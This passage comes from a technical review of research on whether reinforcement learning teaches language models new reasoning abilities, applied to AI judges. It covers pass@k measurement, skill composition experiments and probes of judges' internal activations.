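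The same researchers reproduced the bias in a small image classifier that had seen some handwritten digits far more often than others. The more unequal the early training, the longer GRPO took to learn the rare digits. In a language model, training on easy mathematics problems lowered pass@128 on all three of their tests, by 1.8 to 4.7 points. Training only on hard problems raised it on two tests, by 1.1 and 0.2 points, and lowered it by 0.9 on the third. When they trained on the hard problems for four times as long, the model forgot easier ones and its overall pass@128 fell, but it solved a growing share of the problems its base model had always failed. The bias can therefore be overcome, but a judge trained on a general mixture, in which one pair in a hundred involves medicines, is in a less favourable situation because its training isn't concentrated on the rare cases.

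Reinforcement learning may fail to teach a model to solve a problem even when the model produces some correct attempts. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. For 30% of these problems, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters produced correct, rewarded attempts in each of three training runs but still solved the problem less than 10% of the time at the end of each run. The model learned only 26% of the problems in all three runs.

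According to the formula, reward should have made those correct attempts nearly certain. To find out why it didn't, the researchers reused earlier successes so that every group of eight contained exactly one correct attempt, sampled groups of 64, loosened the limit on how far a token's probability can shift, and removed the KL penalty. None of these changes made the correct attempts as likely as the formula predicted. The correct attempts were not unusually improbable under the base model either.

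The unlearnable problems did differ in the quality of the model's reasoning. When GPT-5-mini graded attempts that had reached the right answer, those on the unlearnable problems scored worst, and their quality barely improved with training. In one example, the model describes a solid as a square, multiplies an area by an arbitrary fraction and arrives at the correct volume, 32. Rewarding that attempt reinforces steps that don't help solve other problems. The weight changes produced by rewarding such attempts were also unlike those from the rest of the training set, so learning to solve other problems didn't help the model solve these.

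Judges probably suffer more from this, since they can guess the verdict. The researchers also broke each unlearnable problem into subproblems whose answers would together give the solution, and added these to the training data. The model learned the subproblems readily but still failed most of the original problems. Composable criteria could pose a similar difficulty for a judge, which could learn what each drug does to CYP3A4 and still not put the two facts together. The experiments covered only mathematics and models of up to 3 billion parameters, so larger models may combine their skills more easily.

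### Why pass@k does not work for verdicts

Most of this evidence comes from models that solve mathematics problems or write code, and none of it comes from training a judge. The studies' main measure, pass@k, can't be applied directly to verdicts, because even a judge that flips a coin between two options has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten tries (pass@10).

A base model can overtake a trained judge on pass@k just by guessing. Suppose a trained judge always gives the same verdict on a given pair and is right on 80% of pairs. Its pass@k is 80% for every k. A base model that picks between the two answers at random scores 50% with one attempt, 75% with two and 87.5% with three, so it overtakes the trained judge at the third attempt. On a plot, this crossing would look just like the result from mathematics, but it would show only that the trained judge had become consistent.

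The useful measure is whether any of k critiques identifies the real flaw. To apply it, researchers need answers with known flaws, such as the clinical records into which Ghafouri inserted errors. They would give the base model and the trained judge the same prompt, sample many critiques from each, and count a critique as successful only if it identifies the flaw and explains why it matters. The usual pass@k formula then applies, and lucky guesses are unlikely to succeed.

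A critique can still catch the flaw by luck if it lists every conceivable danger. Comparing it with a critique of a matched answer that lacks the flaw can correct for this. In the simvastatin case, the matched answer would recommend amoxicillin, which doesn't block CYP3A4, so any warning about an interaction would count as a false alarm. If the base model warns about clarithromycin in 3 critiques out of 1,000 and almost never about amoxicillin, it has the criterion, and a trained judge that gives the warning in 600 out of 1,000 has learned to use it more often. If the base model never gives the warning, the next step is to ask it about each drug separately to find out whether the criterion is composable or absent.

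Scoring reasons instead of answers could also change conclusions about the effect of reinforcement learning. Mathematics researchers use a similar measure, CoT-pass@k, which requires both the reasoning and the final answer to be correct. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that used this measure and found that reinforcement learning encouraged correct reasoning more than ordinary pass@k had suggested.

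## Evidence that reinforcement learning builds new abilities

Most of the evidence for reweighting comes from mathematics and programming. Base models are trained on so much of both that nobody can say exactly which skills they had before reinforcement learning. Several groups have therefore invented tasks that are very unlikely to appear in pretraining data and taught models the basic skills those tasks require, so they know what each model could already do.

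### Learning by composition

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions with meaningless names that transform a string of letters. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicate letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". The researchers first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of one function at a time and had it work out the output. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained. This trained the model to apply each function from its name alone, but none of the training examples combined two functions.

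The model then received problems such as func_2(func_16(x)) during reinforcement learning and was rewarded only for the correct final string. It saw no function definitions or worked solutions. The researchers also split the functions into two sets, trained the model on combinations from one, and tested it on combinations from the other.

The model trained on problems with at most two nested functions, yet its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. A copy trained only on single functions reached about 90% on those, but stayed below 25% on two nested functions and near zero on three or more. Another copy repeatedly imitated its own correct solutions to the two-function problems, a method called rejection fine-tuning, and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports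 a similar contrast for a small model that rewrites strings of symbols. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved early and then stalled, while with reinforcement learning it went on to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

The types of error also changed. On three-function problems, more than half of the original model's answers ignored the nesting, for instance by working out one function and stopping. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, none of its answers did, and the most common failure was a mistake within a single function.

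The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions raised this to 35%, while practice on single functions raised it to only about 20%. A model with the string training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

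On problems with five nested functions, the trained model's lead over its base grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. With one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, because the base model could already solve many of those problems some of the time.

That last result suggests that the learning began when rare correct solutions to two-function problems earned rewards and became common, which is ordinary reweighting. But the formula for the ideal policy applies to each prompt separately, and it leaves a prompt's outputs unchanged if none of them can earn a reward in training. No problem with three or more functions appeared in training, so the formula can't explain the gains on those problems. The model must have learned something general from the two-function problems, presumably to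 work out the inner function and pass the result outwards.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested whether a model could find a new arrangement of the same length, since longer nesting might only repeat a familiar step. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers, but left out every puzzle built on the form A/B + C and its four-number extensions. The base model could write such expressions, but hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. The trained model learned to use them in the right places, first with three numbers and then with four. As with the steering vectors of Venhoff and colleagues, the base model could already produce the expressions it needed but could not tell when to use them.

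Some arrangements remained difficult, such as A/(B − C/D), where a model has to write the division before it has worked out what to divide by. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used a form like this, compared with 88% when the division separated two equal halves.

### Why practising the parts is not enough

In these experiments, a model needs to know each part, but more practice on the parts does little to help it combine them. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, using nearly the same string functions. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions with three operations each, then trained copies of it with equal amounts of reinforcement learning on different problems. They measured accuracy on four-operation combinations that neither stage had covered. Accuracy was 4.8% after fine-tuning alone, 14.8% after adding reinforcement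 learning on single operations, and 42.6% after adding reinforcement learning on three-operation problems instead.

The researchers also removed eight of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell on combinations involving those functions. Training on the missing functions individually did not restore accuracy on longer combinations, but adding combinations that contained them did.

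Mathematics shows the same asymmetry. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, so developers should not rely on training each skill separately. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing training problems in pairs, so that the second could be solved only with the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 73.7%, against 46.4% for one trained on the problems separately. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%, so the effect is not limited to very small models.

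In other experiments, reinforcement learning could not teach models to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems in which each part needed the previous answer. If the supervised data included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If it didn't, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve every part. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) reached a similar conclusion from program-writing tasks with models of up to 32 billion parameters. They found that supervised examples teach models to combine skills, and that reinforcement learning maintains this ability but does not extend it to deeper combinations.

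Part of this conflict probably comes from how hard the first training problems were. Yuan and colleagues' model trained on two-function problems, some of which it could already solve. The models in *Select and Improve* started with chains of three to five parts. A model that has never combined parts will seldom complete such a chain by chance, and until it does, there is nothing to reward.

### Gains at the edge of competence

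If that explanation is right, the gains should depend on how difficult the training problems are for the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by controlling all of their models' training data. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on synthetic word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning steps and its answer were both right, so lucky answers could not inflate pass@k.

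On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever range of problems it trained on. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model occasionally solved problems of that length, which is why Zhang and colleagues call them the edge of its competence. Training on them also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or much too hard did not produce these gains.

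A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a new setting, such as problems about teachers in a school when nearly all the others concerned animals in a zoo. When the new setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to apply its arithmetic there, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used that setting. When simple two-operation examples in the new setting made up 1%, the trained model could solve problems with up to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning may therefore be much more likely to teach a judge a criterion that appeared a few times in its base model's pretraining data than one that never appeared.

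A model early in pretraining has more left to learn, so reinforcement learning might expand its abilities more. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on the GSM8K word problems from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the same copies on worked solutions to the training questions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model how to solve those questions, leaving little for it to discover through reinforcement learning.

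Some runs from the earliest copies never improved, and the gains were weaker on harder competition problems. Thirty-two attempts are also too few to show that an ability is new, because a base model may succeed only with more attempts, as happened with graph colouring. The comparison still matters for judges, because JudgeLRM, J1 and J4R all started from fine-tuned models, which may have had less left to discover than a model straight from pretraining.

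In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also skipped fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, training models of up to a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that training first expands what the model can solve and later makes it solve those problems more reliably. But they describe the early gains as unlocking dormant abilities, and write that reinforcement learning cannot invent mathematical concepts missing from the pretraining data.

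Reweighting alone could produce the early rise. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has a pass@1024 of about 1%. If training raises that rate to one in 1,000, pass@1024 becomes 64%, even though the model could already produce the solution before training. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence because they tested models on problems beyond any rewarded in training.

A falling pass@k is also ambiguous, because it shows only the net change in how many problems a model can solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model could solve. Between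 the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, and that reflects its true success rate, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. Further updates can't raise it, but they still concentrate the model's outputs on a few solutions. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Some of the questions that only the trained models answered in Wu and colleagues' comparison may therefore reflect new abilities, even though the losses outnumbered the gains.

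### Three regimes

Qu argues that the two sides have mostly studied models in different starting states, and proposes two measurements to distinguish those states before training. Coverage is the model's success rate on the weakest component skill, which Qu tests by naming the operation and supplying any intermediate result. Full-solution support is how often the model already produces a complete, valid solution. Qu estimates it with pass@k at the largest k the compute budget allows, then reads a sample of the successes to see how many reached the answer by invalid reasoning.

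If coverage and support are both high (amplification), training should raise pass@1 much more than pass@k at high k. If coverage is high but support is low (composition-limited), training might raise both pass@1 and pass@k, provided that it finds some complete solutions to reward. If coverage and support are both low (acquisition-limited), the model probably needs some other kind of training before rewards can help.

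Qu tried this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Each test problem required two to four operations in sequence, including both F and G. Qu varied the supervised training and then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@1 before and after.

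| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| F only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

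In the second row, all three models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Two of them still solved none afterwards, so performing each operation well was not enough. The third, Gemma, improved greatly because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, which gave training something to reward.

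*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on whether the model had already learned the component skills. The task was to combine remembered information with information in the prompt. When the model had learned both component skills, reinforcement learning gave it a lead over its earlier version that persisted up to 512 attempts. When its component skills were insufficient, the earlier version caught up by 32 attempts.

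The last row of the table shows a problem with the coverage measurement. Those models had seen G only inside combined examples, and they failed nearly every test of G alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions. A model can therefore fail a component test even though it can use the component. Qu also concedes that the experiments don't establish whether coverage predicts anything that support doesn't.

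### What the regimes predict for one criterion

None of these experiments trained a judge, so applying their results to judging is an inference. For example, a judge might apply the criterion "the conclusion relies on a source that the answer itself discredits" to an answer about whether a herbal extract lowers blood pressure. The answer describes a trial that found a 12-point drop and mentions two paragraphs later that the journal retracted the trial because the data were invented. It still cites the 12-point drop to conclude that the extract works. To catch this, a judge has to combine four checks, each of which researchers could test separately.

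| Check | How to test it alone |
|---|---|
| Find what the conclusion depends on | Give the judge the conclusion and a numbered list of the answer's claims, and ask which ones support it |
| Recognise that a passage discredits a source | Show it a notice of retraction or of a corrected spelling mistake, and ask whether the results can still be trusted |
| Match two mentions of one source | Ask whether "the 12-point drop" and "the retracted trial" refer to the same study |
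| Decide whether other evidence is enough | Remove the trial and ask whether the remaining claims justify the conclusion |

A judge that passes these four tests 97%, 95%, 80% and 92% of the time has a coverage of 80%. If its errors are independent, it would pass all four only about 68% of the time, even when a prompt leads it through each one.

Researchers could measure support as in the simvastatin case, by counting how many of perhaps 1,000 critiques explain that the answer depends on the retracted trial. This criterion calls for two matched answers without the flaw. In one, the trial has not been retracted. The other mentions the retraction but bases its conclusion on a different, sound trial. The second control is especially useful because it would expose a judge that simply penalises the word "retracted". Such a judge would catch the original flaw but would also penalise a warning that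 improves the answer.

If 5 of the 1,000 critiques explain the flaw and the judge passes the component tests, this is a case of amplification. Training should make the explanation more common if enough training pairs depend on it, and the improvement should extend to answers about other subjects. The chance of getting at least one good critique in 1,000 would hardly change, since it was already above 99%.

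A judge that passes every component test but never connects the checks is composition-limited. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested on missing facts were close to this, since they did much better once the researchers split the task into steps. Whether reinforcement learning helps would depend on whether the judge connects the checks in some training critique and is rewarded for it, as happened with Gemma.

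The choice of training pairs should also matter. Many of J1's pairs can be decided by a single check, such as whether the final number is correct, so training on them resembles practice on single functions. Pairs that require combining two checks would be closer to the two-function problems, where training worked. The transfer from strings to Countdown suggests that a judge could practise on other combinations, such as comparing a dose with a patient's weight, and then combine checks when judging sources. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, though, the model still left most of the three-number puzzles unsolved.

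The judge is acquisition-limited if it fails one of the checks however the question is worded. For example, the answer might discredit the trial by noting that it had no control group, and the judge might not know why that matters. The 0.1% result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that rewards would then help little, even with many such pairs in training, and that the judge would have to get the missing knowledge from elsewhere.

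Judges differ from the models in these experiments in one way that changes the last two predictions. A wrong procedure almost never produces the right string, so Qu's models earned no rewards and stayed as they were. A judge that misses the flaw still picks the better answer about half the time. Kong and colleagues prove that a useful step is more common among rewarded attempts than among all attempts, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p)Δ. Here p is how often the step occurs and Δ is how much it raises the chance of success. Dividing by the overall success rate gives the exact difference:

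share among rewarded attempts − p = p(1 − p)Δ / (overall success rate)

Suppose the step occurs in one attempt in 1,000. In a string problem that only this step can solve, Δ is 1 and the overall success rate is 0.001, so every rewarded attempt contains the step. For a judge that is right 95% of the time with the step and 50% without it, Δ is 0.45 and the success rate is about 0.5, so only 0.19% of the critiques rewarded for a correct verdict contain the step.

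Training would therefore probably change a composition-limited or acquisition-limited judge. If answers that mention retractions usually lose in the training pairs, the judge would learn to mark down any answer that mentions one, and its accuracy on similar pairs would rise. The answer that warns about the retracted trial without relying on it would expose this shortcut, because a judge that had learned the real criterion would have no reason to mark it down. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' remedy of training only on problems the model failed all eight times would not transfer easily to judges. A judge that guesses gets all eight verdicts wrong on only 1 pair in 256, so the remedy would mostly select pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong and skip those it can't tell apart.

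## What judges represent internally but do not report

When an AI judge approves a dangerous answer, its activations may contain no information about the danger, or they may contain information that the verdict doesn't reflect. A probe can help distinguish these cases even if the judge never mentions the danger.

To build one, researchers run the judge on answer pairs whose better answer they already know. They record its activations just before the verdict as a list of numbers h, then look for weights w and a constant b that make this prediction as accurate as possible:

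P(first answer is better) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The judge doesn't change. The researchers then try the probe on new pairs. If the probe is often right where the judge is wrong, the activations contained useful information that the verdict didn't reflect. If the probe also fails, the information may be missing or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

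### Fifty judges and misleading answers

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges with what a probe could read from the judges' activations. Their main test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer in each pair looks better, for example by being longer or more polished. They took each verdict from the probabilities the judge assigned to the possible verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers. The judges agreed with the human labels on 45.6% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, while the probe scored 84.6%. On the easy part of LLMBar, the median judge scored 89%.

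The probe's results could simply reflect answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer is right on 79.9% of these pairs. To test this, the researchers measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and used linear regression to remove from the activations whatever those features could predict. A probe trained on the remainder scored 68.6%. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%.

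Another control tests whether information about the test pairs leaked into training. Shuffling the labels before training leaves the probe nothing real to learn, so a score well above 50% would mean there was a leak. With shuffled labels and the surface features removed, the probe scored 50.7%.

Correcting for surface features cut the probe's lead over chance from 34.6 points to 18.6, so those features account for almost half of it. The correction could remove too much, because some short answers are better for being concise, and removing length discards that information too. It could also miss a surface feature that nobody measured and that the probe may still rely on.

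### Decodable, influential and used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about information inside a judge. The information is decodable if a probe can extract it, causally influential if changing it changes the verdict, and used if the judge relied on it to reach the verdict in question.

Their probes show only that the preference information can be decoded. To study what influences the verdict, they edited the activations of 41 judges during a run. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at a single layer with those from a run with the two answers swapped. In the median judge, this replacement began to reverse the verdict when made 58% of the way through the network, well before the verdict became readable at 91%. In another experiment, they switched off the attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) most responsible for position bias.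 This removed 33–54% of the bias, while switching off randomly chosen heads removed about 3%.

The judges' activations also contained a direction that carried the preference for longer answers. Removing this direction eliminated the preference, but the judges agreed with the human labels no more often than before. So a judge can lose a bad criterion without starting to apply a better one, even when a probe can decode information that would support the better one. The experiments don't show that any judge used that information.

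Training might connect what judges represent internally to the verdicts they report. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 256 human labels raised the average accuracy of four judges on adversarial LLMBar from 43.7% to 88.1%. A small probe trained on the same labels reached 77.4%. The fine-tuning was supervised rather than reinforcement learning, but a reward for correct verdicts would come from the same kind of label. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to prefer short answers, since always choosing the shorter answer scores about 80%.

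### Where probes add little

The advantage varies greatly across the eight sets of answer pairs that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only length, of the judges' verdicts, and of a probe on the judges' activations.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
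| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Probes help most where length predicts the label well. They hardly help on JudgeBench, where the probe scored 54.8% and the verdicts scored 51.6%. Averaging the verdicts over both orders gave nearly the same score as the probe.

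These judges may lack the criterion, or they may not have done the working needed to apply it. JudgeBench consists of correct and incorrect answers to hard questions, and recognising the correct one can take several steps. Until a judge has worked through those steps, there is no result for a probe to detect, though the judge might reach one while writing a critique. Researchers therefore can't use a failed probe to distinguish a composition-limited judge from an acquisition-limited one, because the finished criterion is missing from the activations of both. They would have to test the component checks separately.

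It is less likely that linear probes don't work on these texts. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, linear probes on JudgeBench predicted which verdicts would change when the answers swapped places, with an AUROC between 0.621 and 0.850. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random verdict that changes than to a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges' activations therefore contained information about how stable their verdicts were. The four small judges in that study were right on 60–69% of the pairs with stable verdicts and on 47–51% of the others. The comparison is loose because these judges wrote a short explanation first.

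On JudgeBench, fine-tuned judges and probes both scored 53.7% with 256 labels, slightly below the untrained judges' verdicts. Fine-tuning can change how the judge computes, so it should have had a better chance than probes of finding the answer if the activations held it in a more complicated form. This result favours the view that the information wasn't there before the verdict, although more labels or better training settings might have changed the result.

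A failed probe is weak evidence that a judge lacks the relevant information. In the same experiment, the small probe scored 59.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of response pairs labelled for safety. The judges' verdicts scored 66.7%, and fine-tuning raised this to 75.3%. The fine-tuned judges either used information that the probe couldn't extract or learned the labellers' standard from the examples.

Scoring single answers against a rubric gave another null result. Mukherjee and Sitaram used two benchmarks in Indian languages, each with 80 human scores. They expected the probes to have no advantage over the judges' reported scores, because an answer scored alone can't win by being longer than a rival. The probes' predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.017 and −0.053, and the judges' reported scores at −0.006 and 0.013, all close to zero. The same result would appear if the judges couldn't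 assess text in these languages, or if 80 scores were too few to train a probe.

### Scores for news summaries

A larger test of single-answer scoring favoured the probes. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that three experts had each rated from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Two 27-billion-parameter judges scored every summary on each criterion. The team then passed the judges' activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each judge and criterion, they picked the 42 to 87 features most unevenly split between well-rated and badly rated summaries, and trained probes on 1,280 of the summaries.

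The table shows agreement with the median expert rating on the other 320 summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, reported score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, reported score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
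| Consistency with the article | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, though the two differences for relevance are small enough that they could be due to chance. The fluency result is less dramatic than it looks because much of the disagreement between the judges and the experts was about where to place the summaries on the scale. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and both judges were much harsher, but they still ranked the summaries in roughly the right direction. The rubric may have contributed to the harshness, since it required text without formatting problems and the summaries are all in lower case.

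Haldar and colleagues tested this by training a second model on the same expert ratings, using only the probabilities the judge assigned to scores 1 to 5. For fluency, that raised agreement to 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen, closing most of the gap. The activations still predicted better, by 0.178 for Gemma and 0.208 for Qwen. Thirteen surface features of the summaries, such as sentence length and punctuation, predicted almost nothing.

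The features also differed by criterion. When the researchers selected features separately on two halves of the training summaries, the two sets for the same criterion overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen, while sets for different criteria overlapped by only 62% and 40%. The judges therefore represented more than a single distinction between good and bad writing. The meaning of the features is less clear. Automatically generated descriptions of Gemma's features mostly concern numbers, code and unrelated topics, perhaps because the researchers recorded the activations just before the judge produced a number.

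### Changes during reinforcement learning

None of these experiments compares a judge before and after reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from models that learned to solve mathematics problems. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, at 13 points during training that rewarded correct answers. They took school word problems the model had solved, put a mistake into an early step of each solution, such as adding 3 to a number, and had the model write the rest. They then tested whether a probe could tell the flawed solutions from the originals at a later number that depended on the altered step.

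The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout. That range is smaller than the uncertainty in a single measurement, and the results for two other types of mistake were equally flat. The model's accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over the same period. To check that their method could detect a change, the researchers trained probes to distinguish early from late checkpoints. These probes reached 0.93 at the final answer but were close to chance during the reasoning. Training seems to have changed how the model produced its answer while leaving its representation of mistakes about as easy to decode as before.

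The study trained one small model on arithmetic, and the model gained only 3.3 points, so there may have been little internal change to find. The training rewarded correct answers rather than the detection of mistakes, whereas a judge's reward for its verdict can depend directly on noticing an error. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study can't show what happened before then.

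*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used one sparse autoencoder to track the same features in a small instruction-tuned model before GRPO training on mathematics problems and at 12 later points. About 86% of the total strengthening of features took place in the first 50 steps. The main changes were in roughly ten late-layer features, mostly connected with formatting. Adding the strengthened features to the base model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after training. Ignoring format, training had raised accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

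The reasoning itself improved over a further 2,000 steps, with accuracy regardless of format rising from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also identified features the model needed for arithmetic, which stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. A judge might improve in the same way, by keeping a consideration active until the verdict.

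Reinforcement learning can also change how much a probe can extract. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained new probes at every step of a GRPO run that raised a small model's accuracy on competition problems from 64.7% to 76.2%. A problem's difficulty for people stayed as easy to decode or became easier, while its difficulty for other language models became less decodable in the early and middle layers, by up to 50%. Difficulty for people was already easy to decode before training, so even this case shows an existing representation becoming stronger rather than a new one appearing.

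AUROC can stay steady even when the representation changes, because a new probe can learn the changed representation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that GRPO left the difference between reasoning and factual recall decodable but substantially changed the direction that encodes it. Bangera and Gupta suggest that an error probe trained on the base model should keep working throughout reinforcement learning. Anyone using such a probe to monitor a judge would need to test this first.

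### Did the probe find the criterion or learn it?

A probe learns from labels too, so it may learn a criterion that the judge never had. Any model that reads the simvastatin patient's conversation has to represent which drugs are mentioned. If answers recommending clarithromycin usually lose in the training pairs, a probe can learn to score them lower, even when the judge doesn't represent the interaction between the two drugs.

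The probe may have learned to recognize better answers partly from its training labels, rather than only reading out what the judge already represents. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it destroys the information the probe would learn from. It shows only that the probe can't score well by accident. Removing surface features excludes nine simple shortcuts but leaves every other property of the text available. The gain on LLMBar appeared in all 50 judges, including one with just 360 million parameters. Perhaps even that model represents which answer is better, but the probe may have learned some of this from the labels.

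Limiting the probe's input is a better safeguard. Mukherjee and Sitaram built a second probe that received only one number per layer, the verdict the judge would have given if it had stopped at that layer. For a judge with 24 billion parameters, this probe had 41 adjustable values, which left it little room to construct a criterion of its own. Across the 50 judges, it scored 75.8% on adversarial LLMBar and 61.0% after the researchers removed the surface features. The provisional verdicts tended to favour the wrong answer at every layer, so part of the 75.8% may come from the probe reversing them. The 61.0% is better evidence that the judges held relevant information, but it is a much smaller effect than the headline 84.6%.

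Haldar and colleagues address a different part of the objection by training on the judge's score probabilities with the same expert ratings. The probe's remaining advantage therefore can't come merely from having seen the experts' scale, but it could still come from learning what the experts value. The training and test sets also included summaries of the same articles, so the test didn't show whether the probes would work on new articles.

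Results on new kinds of data give more reason for doubt. A probe that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on LLMBar lowered accuracy by 29 points when they applied it unchanged to RewardBench 2. A probe trained on several datasets did carry over to a new dataset, but it raised accuracy by only 3 points. A general criterion should have transferred better, so much of what the probes extracted was probably specific to each benchmark.

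A stricter test would keep the relevant facts out of the labels. Researchers could train a probe on interactions among blood thinners and antidepressants, then see whether it flags clarithromycin with simvastatin but not amoxicillin with simvastatin. The labels couldn't have taught the probe about those drugs, so success would mean that the knowledge came from the judge's activations. They could then alter that information inside the judge and see whether its verdict changes.

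## Teaching a judge from real-world outcomes

A judge trained on another model's verdicts can learn that model's standards, including its mistakes. JudgeLRM's labels came from GPT-4, and most of J1's pairs relied on a language model to write the worse answer. Labels that record real-world outcomes can contain information that no model has, so they are a better test of whether verdict rewards can teach a new criterion. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, training a family of judges called Scientific Judge to predict which of two research papers has more citations.

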